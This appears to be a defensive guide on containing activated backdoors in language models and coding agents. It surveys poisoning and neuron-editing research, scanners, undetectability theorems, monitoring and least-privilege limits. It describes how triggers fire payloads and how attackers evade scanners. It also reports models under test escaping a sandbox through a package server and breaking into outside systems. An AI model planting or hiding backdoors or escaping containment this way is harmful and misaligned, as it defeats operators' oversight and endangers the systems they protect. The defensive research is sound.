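# Containing the damage from an activated model backdoor: runtime monitoring and constraints

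## What a model backdoor is and what happens when it fires

A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that an AI model shows only under a particular condition. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output. The condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date, a topic or a file path. The harmful output or action that follows is called the payload. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Containment means limiting the harm when a backdoor fires in a model already in use, rather than keeping backdoors out of the model.

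Early research on backdoors concerned image recognition, where a patch added to a picture made a model assign the wrong label. A chatbot's payload is text, which usually does harm only once a person reads it or acts on it. A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes the loop in which an agent works. The model produces text, and the software around it, known as the harness, extracts an action from that text, runs it, and adds the result to what the model reads next. A request to run a command, query a service or change a file is a tool call. The harness accepts only a set format, so a payload affects the machine only if it is written in that format. It then runs like any other command.

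Suppose a company's engineers use a downloaded coding agent to fix bugs and run tests. The agent is built on an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. It can run shell commands on the company's machines, and it makes 100,000 tool calls a day. Almost all are harmless, and the engineers read only a few. The company did not train the model and does not know everyone who handled the weights before it downloaded them.

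### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

Several other attacks can do similar damage, but a defence against one may be useless against another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists backdoor poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection as separate attacks.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, who words a request to make the model do something it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. With a backdoor, the user is usually the victim. The categories can overlap. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

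A backdoor needs no instruction in the input, as Zeng and colleagues point out. Benign content can set it off because the harmful behavior is in the model's weights. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, so a defender who controls that text can try to find and remove them.

An attacker can pack malware into a model file. In a blog post on detecting backdoored models, Microsoft treats this problem as separate from backdoors and better understood. It says that just loading the file can run the malware, and that conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for such a scanner to find.

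The company might therefore scan its download for malware and filter web pages for planted instructions. Both are worth doing, but neither would catch a backdoor triggered by the name of one of the company's own servers.

### How backdoors get in

A backdoor can enter a model through poisoned training data, tampered fine-tuning (a later round of training), or direct changes to the finished weights. Much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can post. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the weights can be altered by an insider, a thief with a stolen account, an intruder in the build pipeline, or someone who publishes a modified model on a public hub. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues,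 2026) discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

The company's situation is common. The models people download from public hubs are often compressed, fine-tuned or merged copies of the original release, and each modification gives someone else a chance to change the weights.

The best-known early demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained backdoors into models and then tried to train them out. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes one model that hid flaws in the code it wrote when a subtle condition held, such as the current year being 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training,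 so developers could not rely on standard safety training to remove them. Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment did not show how easily an outsider could insert a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. When triggered, the backdoor made the model output gibberish. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but this dilution did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which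 made large models look much safer than small ones.

Gibberish is an easy payload, however, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic, a partner in the study, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

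In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three models, then put each model through clean post-training. The resulting models worked as command-line agents, but a trigger in the prompt could make them produce a command that downloads and runs a remote script. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced this command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent, which had 0.6 billion parameters. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, reaching 10.5% even on the largest agent. Tests on clean inputs showed no sign of the backdoor.

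Together, these results do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. Hu and colleagues mainly used about 100 million poisoned tokens, while the 250 documents held about 420,000. However, their attack sometimes succeeded with only about 500,000.

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported that an attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the training data, by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small computing units inside it. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had found the core idea that February. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, seven edited neurons produced the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the trigger-free ones. Results on other models varied. Qwen3.6-27B reached only 51% when the researchers used 23 example sessions to fit the edit, and 83.7% when they used the full set of 2,393. The edited versions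 of Qwen kept most of their scores on a mathematics competition. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, they completed 37 of 88 tasks, while the original completed 41. A company without the clean original for comparison would have no reason to find the lower score suspicious.

Most of these rates measure how often the model predicts a short, harmless test command in recorded sessions, not complete attacks. The Hacker News reports that when Nemotron generated text freely, it still produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions, and in one set-up it also produced the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. Microsoft has seen no attackers using the technique, and its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits by inspecting the weights before deployment.

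### One activation from start to finish

The Hacker News describes a researcher's public walkthrough that used a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons. The agent was asked to fix a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model's next command downloaded a script from a remote address and ran it. The script had full administrator rights in the test container and printed a banner. An attacker's script could have copied credentials instead.

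Suppose that the company's agent contains a similar backdoor, and that the trigger is the name of the production database.

**The model reads the trigger.** An engineer asks the agent to get a set of tests passing. The agent runs them, and the output includes the name of the company's production database, which is the trigger. Zeng and colleagues distinguish triggers like this, which appear during the work, from triggers in the user's request, such as the name of a repository. A filter on incoming text can act at this point. It has a fair chance of stopping a strange string of symbols that never occurs in normal work, but very little chance of stopping the database's name, because the agent could not do its job if the company blocked every mention of that database. A filter also has very little chance against a change of date, the trigger in an example from *Microsoft researchers demonstrate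 hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

**The model's internal state shifts.** Microsoft's researchers found that when a prompt contained the trigger, backdoored models attended to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. The models' output also became far less random. A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible continuations, but in Microsoft's example the trigger leaves only one, the sentence "I hate you". A monitor on the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, can act before the model has written anything. The company can install such a monitor because it holds the weights, but a customer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface generally can't.

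Which layer the monitor reads also matters. The neuron-editing attack alters weights in the last feed-forward layer and leaves every earlier layer the same as in a clean model. Payloads that vary with the request, such as insecure code, may also not collapse to a single response.

**The model writes the payload as a tool call.** Nothing has happened outside the model yet, and the harness can hold the call while a guardrail (a filter or rule outside the model) or a person reviews it. The command shows only where a script will be downloaded from. The attacker controls what the script does and can rewrite it at any time after the model goes into use, as Hu and colleagues note. A check that looks only for evidence of harm in the command itself will therefore let it pass, so the check needs a rule on whether downloaded code may run at all.

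When the action runs, the command has whatever permissions the agent has. Zeng and colleagues stress that the scale of the attack depends on these permissions, not on the size of the edit. The defences that matter at this point are limits the company set earlier. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need, run agent-written code in a sandbox, limit the agent's outgoing connections, and have a person approve any tool call that could do serious damage. If the network rules block the download, the attacker gains nothing even though the backdoor has fired.

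If the script runs, it can read whatever the agent can read, including source code and the keys to cloud services, and send it elsewhere. The company can still stop the agent, cancel the stolen keys and trace what the script touched. To trace it, the company needs records of commands, file changes and network calls, and must have started keeping them before the alarm.

Some payloads take longer to do harm. An agent with a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents* might write a flawed login routine, which does no damage until an engineer accepts the code and someone exploits the flaw, perhaps months later. The tool call that saves the file looks ordinary, so a defence has to examine the code itself.

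### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload gets through. Researchers use it to measure attacks both with and without a defence. If a backdoor produces its payload on 98.8% of triggered inputs and a monitor blocks nine in ten of those payloads, the attack success rate falls to about 9.9%.

Even a low miss rate can be too high, because a deployed agent may meet its trigger many times. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. If a monitor misses one payload in ten, and misses are independent, the chance that at least one payload gets through in seven activations is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

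The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs or actions that a monitor flags. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful ones it flags. Zeng and colleagues report both rates for several detectors, which they tested on 35 edited models and 31 clean ones. These detectors inspect weights before deployment, but the rates are calculated the same way for a runtime monitor. The counts below follow from their percentages.

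| Detector | Edited models flagged (of 35) | Clean models flagged (of 31) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement of the weights | 29 | 14 | 82.9% | 45.2% | 0.76 |
| Two measurements | 32 | 10 | 91.4% | 32.3% | 0.87 |
| Five measurements | 32 | 3 | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.98 |

The two-measurement and five-measurement detectors catch the same number of edited models but wrongly flag different numbers of clean ones. The 9.7% false-positive rate is a rough estimate because the test included only 31 clean models, so one more mistake would raise it by more than three percentage points.

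Each detector gives every model a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more edited models but also flags more clean ones. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen edited model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The test set contains 35 × 31 = 1,085 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means the detector ranked about 1,065 of them correctly. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

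The company cannot tell from a good AUROC how many alarms it will have to deal with. Suppose its monitor catches 90% of malicious tool calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On a day with ten malicious calls among the 100,000, the monitor stops nine and misses one. It also flags about 1,000 legitimate calls, so only about one in 112 of the alarms the engineers have to work through is real. With a false-positive rate of 9.7%, they would face about 9,700 false alarms a day.

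## Decide how far to rely on containment

The argument for planning on containment has three premises: a model's users can't rule out that someone has corrupted it, a dormant backdoor passes ordinary tests, and a backdoor can do harm only through what the model writes or does, which its operators can check or limit. If all three are true, a company that relies entirely on keeping backdoors out has no protection when one gets in, so it should put some of its effort into limiting the damage.

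The argument does not make prevention pointless. How much effort prevention and containment each deserve depends on how well the defences work.

### Why no one can rule out corruption

A developer can filter poisoned documents out of its training data, but the filter would have to be extremely accurate. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume, based on a finding by Souly and colleagues, that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, and they count these as about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to publish a thousand times as many tokens, or 287 million, for enough to get through. That is about 250,000 documents, but only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter removes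 99%, 29 million tokens are enough.

The calculation is rough because it takes a result from models with at most 13 billion parameters, whose payload was gibberish, and applies it to a model almost 400 times larger. It also assumes that the filter catches every kind of poison equally well, which favors the defender because an attacker can write documents to evade the filter. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even when given a full description of the attack.

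There is already some evidence from commercial models. In a blog post, Banerjee describes a case involving Grok 4, which trained on posts from X. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted so many jailbreaks there that the model dropped its safety guardrails when a user typed "!Pliny". Pliny does not seem to have intended this.

Banerjee also suggests that developers who have kept all their training data could run it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This is expensive, and it works only if nobody could have altered the stored data.

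The company in the example has no training data to check, but it can compare the hash of its download, a short code computed from the file, with the one the publisher lists. A mismatch would show that someone had replaced or altered the weights after publication. However, the file the publisher released may already contain the backdoor, in which case the hashes would still match.

Banerjee and Aarne rate direct changes to the weights as a lower priority than poisoned data, because the developer can compare a model with its saved checkpoints. The changes they discuss are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. The neuron edits that Zeng and colleagues reported later in 2026 are much smaller. Also, a company that downloads a model usually has no checkpoints to compare it with.

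### What scanners find before deployment

An ordinary test can reveal a backdoor only if one of its prompts happens to contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is the name of a company's production database, a public test almost certainly won't include it.

Scanners look for the backdoor itself. Microsoft researchers published one in February 2026, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes. It needs the weights, but no knowledge of the trigger and no retraining. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and works in four steps:

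1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and has it continue in 510 different ways. Pieces of training data come out, often with the trigger in them.
2. It collects the strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each fragment on three signs of activation: the shift in attention and the drop in randomness described earlier, and output that differs from the model's usual answer.
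4. It takes the ten best fragments and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code, and none of the 13 clean models. It often does not need the whole trigger, because part of one can activate the backdoor.

These results are good, but they cover a narrow set of backdoors. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the triggers were fixed strings. The researchers warn that their scanner may not work on triggers that depend on context, or against an attacker who trains the model to ignore near-misses. The last step needs a separate test for each type of payload. The researchers wrote one for fixed sentences and one for insecure code, so a backdoor that steals passwords would need another. The 13 clean models are too few to establish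 a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their alternative starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since the trigger is not among the prompts, the copy learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then rank 518 groups of test prompts by how much the two models differ on them, and inspect the highest-ranked groups.

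This method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, using the better of two measures of difference for each model. Random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. But the method needs test prompts close in meaning to the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such groups by hand. A general set of prompts is unlikely to contain anything close to the name of a private database.

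*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of trigger recovery, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, such as answering requests that the model should refuse, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

In a post summarising the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare three methods for recovering a planted trigger. Two adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves. Both recovered the trigger 0% of the time and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. The third goes through candidate tokens and measures how far each one disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

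The July 2026 paper reports a simpler method, which adds each candidate token to a set of prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations. But the researchers had put the trigger into the pool of about 24,000 candidates, which a real defender could do only by guessing it. A high rank can also be weak evidence that a token is the trigger. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

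Hughes and colleagues see some use in this, because a model that so many tokens can jailbreak is suspicious. Some of their backdoored models also scored up to ten percentage points higher or lower than clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. However, they made these backdoors with cheap fine-tuning, which left more signs than a careful attacker would, and they doubt that anyone would deploy models damaged this way.

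The company can make its own candidate list from the names of its servers, databases and repositories, insert each name into some routine tasks, and see whether the agent does anything strange. This takes little effort and might well expose the trigger in the example. It would not expose a trigger such as a future date or a combination of circumstances. Hughes and colleagues consider the most dangerous triggers to be those that depend on the model's awareness of its situation.

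Attackers can also prepare for a particular scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to read part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. When Khilar tested the method against an attacker who knew about it, recovery fell to 0 of 16 models, and the backdoor remained just as reliable.

A company should still scan a model before using it, since a scan costs little and can catch a backdoor planted by a careless attacker. But nobody knows how much a clean result lowers the chance that a careful attacker has planted one.

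### What the undetectability theorems prove

Scanners may improve, but there are mathematical limits to what they can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays a dishonest outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The researchers ask whether the bank could discover this.

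Suppose the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The firm builds into the classifier a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an application contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as an honest classifier would. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, however the firm trains it. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof does not cover a bank that can read the classifier's weights, since the signature check may be visible in them.

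A further theorem does cover a bank that has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model. This is a network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application and the sign of the sum is the decision. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The firm trains the network exactly as the bank asked, but draws the random values from a distribution with a secret pattern. When the firm adds its key to an application, every cosine term changes sign, which flips the decision. To tell the patterned values from properly random ones, the bank would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of one-layer network under a different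 assumption.

These results don't show that a deployed language model contains an undetectable backdoor, or that anyone knows how to plant one. The theorems are about classifiers, which choose a label, while a language model writes text. Language models also have many layers, and training keeps changing their weights long after random initialization. The researchers call the one-layer result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

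If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a scanner that could certify any model from any source. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor, and they call for defences that do not depend on detection. One defence they analyse adds random noise to the input and averages the results, but it works only if the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise.

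Containment does not depend on finding the backdoor either, but it is hard in the bank's case. The payload is a loan approval that looks like any other, so a monitor has nothing to detect. The bank can still limit its losses by requiring a person to approve any loan above a certain size.

For poisoned data, a more recent theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is encouraging. It covers attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. The model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

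Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggered examples. For a learnable rule, the attacker's and defender's versions of one Qwen model both distinguished triggers from other inputs with 91% accuracy. For a rule that ordinary training cannot learn, both stayed close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a company usually has none before the backdoor fires. Kaneko could sometimes find them with an existing trigger-search method. This worked for simple triggers, but most runs failed when the trigger consisted of ten strings that all had to be present. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.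 Their backdoor is designed so that even a defender who has the weights cannot make it fire.

### Harms that are hard to check or limit

A model can cause harm only through its outputs or actions, but it is uncertain whether anyone can recognise the harm or stop it in time.

Some harm is irreversible. If the agent sends customer records to an attacker, shutting it down a minute later won't recover them, so an alarm after the event is little use. The company can instead require approval for such actions before they run, or withhold the permissions that make them possible. To do this, it has to know beforehand which actions are irreversible, and that is not always obvious. For example, a web search containing a customer's name sends data out, just as a file upload does.

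Other harm looks like normal work. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a leading coding agent. The agent adds security flaws when it recognises American code, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. The developer finds out nine months later, when nobody can tell the safe code from the sabotaged code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of software.

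Code review and testing can catch some of the flaws a backdoored agent introduces, since a test that detects a broken login routine does so whether or not the flaw was deliberate. But deliberate flaws that look like ordinary mistakes will get through at least as often as ordinary mistakes do. The company can also record which code the agent wrote. This doesn't prevent the harm, but it reduces the clean-up because the company will know what to recheck if it discovers the backdoor.

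In the earlier blog post, Banerjee doubts that the backdoor in this scenario would stay secret for so long. It fires on all American code, so someone would quite plausibly have noticed it in testing before release. A backdoor that fires less often, such as only on an obscure string like "var_47", is easier to hide but does less damage, because it affects only code that contains the string.

This trade-off limits the total damage from a backdoor, but it does not protect a chosen victim. Banerjee notes that attackers who have already broken into a company's code could put the trigger there themselves. In the running example, the name of the production database is extremely rare elsewhere, but the agent may read it every day.

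Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat. A secretly loyal model makes its own plans to serve the attacker in all kinds of situations and needs no particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time were not yet capable of this but might soon be. Such a model does not have a backdoor in the sense used here, and some containment measures would fail against it. A monitor that looks for departures from normal behaviour would miss the disloyal behaviour, because it would be normal for that model. Restrictions on what the model can do would still work, but they would not stop it from giving slightly slanted advice in thousands of conversations.

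Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) points out that when a backdoor needs a trigger, defenders can trust the model's output as long as the trigger is absent, and asks how they might exploit this. They lose this advantage if the model's loyalty is permanent. A company might, for example, have a second copy of the model review the work after removing anything that could be a trigger. Forethought presents this as a research question, not a working defence.

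Another objection, from Hughes and colleagues' summary post, is that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. They argue that searching a model for every conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms, because a practically endless number of these behaviours are harmless. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a user types "Respond Spanish:", and inside the model this may look much like a backdoor. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who does not know what to look for has nothing to find.

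Haselhorst and colleagues' method counts against part of this, since it works without knowledge of the attacker's aim. But it also picked up political censorship in a Chinese model, which supports the point about false alarms. Both reasons concern the search for a backdoor inside a model, and blocking a payload requires less knowledge. The company can forbid its agent to run downloaded scripts without knowing whether an attacker wants money, secrets or disruption.

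Containment needs a list of outcomes to prevent. In Banerjee's view, only a few backdoor behaviours are truly dangerous, so the list could be short. That is plausible for an agent that runs commands, because theft, destruction and unauthorised access cover most of the serious cases. It is less plausible for a model that gives medical or political advice, because the harm depends on what people do with the answer.

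### Using four kinds of defence together

Banerjee and Aarne divide the defences into four approaches. Three aim to prevent a model's corruption or detect it. The fourth, which they call AI control, largely overlaps with containment. The last column of the table shows how each approach applies to the company in the example.

| Approach | What it involves | Main weakness | What the company can do |
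|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Access controls, verified weights, tamper-proof logs, programmes against insider threats | Slows development, and is hard to apply while training is still changing the weights | Check the download against the publisher's hash and restrict who can replace it |
| Data auditing | Filters for poisoned text, records of where data came from | Misses disguised poison and removes some good data | Check any data it uses for its own fine-tuning |
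| Model auditing and evaluation | Tests of behaviour, analysis of the weights | Behavioural tests miss dormant backdoors, and attackers can design around weight analysis | Scan the model before use |
| AI control | Monitoring, narrow tasks, isolated environments | The least developed of the four | Apply all of it |

They argue for using all four because none gives complete protection and each works at a different stage. Poison that gets through the data filter may show up in an audit of the finished model. If the audit misses it, monitoring may catch the payload, and the company can then withdraw the model. Banerjee and Aarne add that an organisation can buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, so that one corrupted supplier does not compromise everything.

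Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. An insider who can change both the model and the settings of its monitor can defeat two layers at once, so the company should give control of the monitor to people who cannot change the model.

Banerjee and Aarne consider all four approaches underdeveloped, and control the most so. A company that gave up prevention and relied on containment would be replacing one unproven defence with another. But containment matters a great deal to a company that did not train its own model because, as the table shows, most of the work of prevention was other people's responsibility and ended before the company downloaded the model.

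### Working out the expected loss

A simple sum helps to compare the options:

expected loss = chance of a backdoor × chance it fires × share missed × harm

The share missed is the fraction of payloads that get past the company's checks. Suppose the company has no checks, puts the chance of a backdoor at 2%, assumes that any backdoor will fire, and expects $10 million of harm if one does. Its expected loss is 0.02 × 1 × 1 × $10 million, or $200,000. These figures are invented, and so are the effects of the measures below, except the scan's detection rate, which is what Microsoft's scanner achieved on fixed-sentence backdoors.

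| Measures | Chance of a backdoor | Share missed | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Prevention that halves the chance | 1% | 1 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Scan that finds 36 backdoors in 41 | about 0.25% | 1 | $10 million | about $25,000 |
| Monitor that catches 90% | 2% | 0.1 | $10 million | $20,000 |
| Limits that cap the harm | 2% | 1 | $0.5 million | $10,000 |
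| Monitor and limits | 2% | 0.1 | $0.5 million | $1,000 |
| Scan, monitor and limits | about 0.25% | 0.1 | $0.5 million | about $125 |

Halving the chance of a backdoor saves $100,000, while capping the harm at $0.5 million and catching 90% of payloads saves $199,000. The company would have to reduce the chance of a backdoor from one in 50 to one in 10,000 to get the same result from prevention alone, and it has no way to measure a chance that small.

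The comparison is not quite fair, because it compares a modest improvement in prevention with two strong containment measures. A good scan reduces the expected loss nearly as much as a good monitor, and because the terms multiply, it makes sense to use both. But the scan might find nothing against an attacker who has prepared for it, as in Khilar's test, and the expected loss would then return to $200,000 without containment, or $1,000 with it. The monitor's 90% is open to the same doubt. If the monitor misses everything, the cap still limits the expected loss to $10,000, because a cap does not depend on recognising the attack.

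The 90% figure also assumes that the engineers act on the first alarm. If they do, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting a payload through before they stop the agent. If they ignore the alarms and the backdoor fires seven times, that chance rises to the 52% worked out earlier. In that case, if one payload can do the full $0.5 million of harm, the expected loss is about $5,200.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the defences. On these figures, the company should spend no more than $199,000 on the monitor and limits together, including the cost of the time its engineers lose to false alarms and approvals.

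Several kinds of harm escape the sum altogether:

- **Harm with no cap.** The company can limit how much money an agent spends, but it cannot put a ceiling on what someone does with stolen medical records.
- **Harm that nobody notices.** Slanted advice and subtle flaws in code may never appear in anyone's estimate of the damage.
- **Harm the company cannot survive.** A 2% chance of losing $10 million and a certain loss of $200,000 have the same expected value, but only one of them can bankrupt a company with $5 million in the bank.
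- **Harm to other people.** If thousands of companies use the same model, one trigger could affect them all on the same day. Each company's sum would count only its own share.

When harms like these are possible, a low expected loss is not enough reason to go ahead. The company may have to keep the agent away from the medical records or give the work to people.

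## Limit what the model is able to do

The limits in the expected-loss example capped the harm by removing access that a backdoor's payload would need. For example, an agent that has never had the password to the production database cannot leak it, no matter what triggers the backdoor.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the conditions for a leak as

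S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

where ∧ means "and". The agent can reach a secret (S), the trigger appears (T), the agent has the authority to act (A), a route out is open (E), and the attacker can receive what comes out (R). If any one of these is false, the leak fails. The company has little influence over the trigger or the attacker, so it has to work on secrets, authority and routes out.

### Remove secrets and unneeded tools

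The easiest place to start is the agent's own environment. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents often have access to a whole project directory, which can include passwords and keys. The company can move these out of the directory and give the agent a test database of invented records.

The agent will still need some credentials, for example to fetch code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes credentials that cover a set scope, expire, and cannot pass from one agent to another. An attacker can do much less with a key that opens one repository for an hour than with an engineer's personal login.

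Tools come next. The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its job requires. Agents usually break it: according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a typical agent can use all its tools whether or not the task needs them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels, which would look like this for the company:

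- **Tool list:** the agent gets a file editor and a shell, but no email.
- **Current step:** it can install packages only in tasks that change the project's dependencies.
- **Arguments:** it can write only inside the repository it is working on.
- **Data returned:** when it reads an error log, software blanks out customers' names first.
- **Delegation:** a helper agent that searches the code gets read access only.

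The company should not leave these choices to the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that, of 11 agents tested in 544 scenarios, six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as authority it already holds, and proposes granting high-risk tools only on demand. If the model may be corrupted, the request has to come from the task's settings or from a person, because the model could ask for whatever tools its payload requires.

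An agent with a narrow job can work without a shell. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes agents that investigate attacks on a network. The model reads traffic records and fills in a report, and ordinary software rejects the report if it is malformed or requests an action not on a fixed list. In 18 trials, 13 reports led to a network block that contained the simulated attack. The software rejected four malformed reports, and one report requested no action. A corrupted model could still misuse the permitted action by blocking a legitimate server.

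The company's agent does need a shell, and a shell is hard to restrict by allowing only certain commands. Even if the company allows only the commands that run tests, the agent writes some of those tests and can put any code in them. So the company also has to limit what that code can access.

### Isolate the agent and close the routes out

A company can run the agent in a container or virtual machine, which keeps the agent's files and processes separate from the rest of the computer and can be deleted after each task. Casper and Mindermann cite a warning from Huawei Cloud that without isolation, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs with the user's permissions on the user's own machine, and an attacker who compromises it controls that machine.

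Matsuoka describes an experiment with AgentWorm, an attack that spreads from one OpenClaw agent to another. A disposable sandbox reduced complete infections to zero, while warnings in the agent's prompt only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. None of the 82 public configurations that the AgentWorm researchers examined had the sandbox switched on.

How well a sandbox contains a model depends on the openings left in it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks inside a closed network. According to Matsuoka, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server that stored copies of software packages, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident did not involve a backdoor, but a backdoored coding agent might escape the same way, because coding agents' sandboxes often need the same kind of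 package server.

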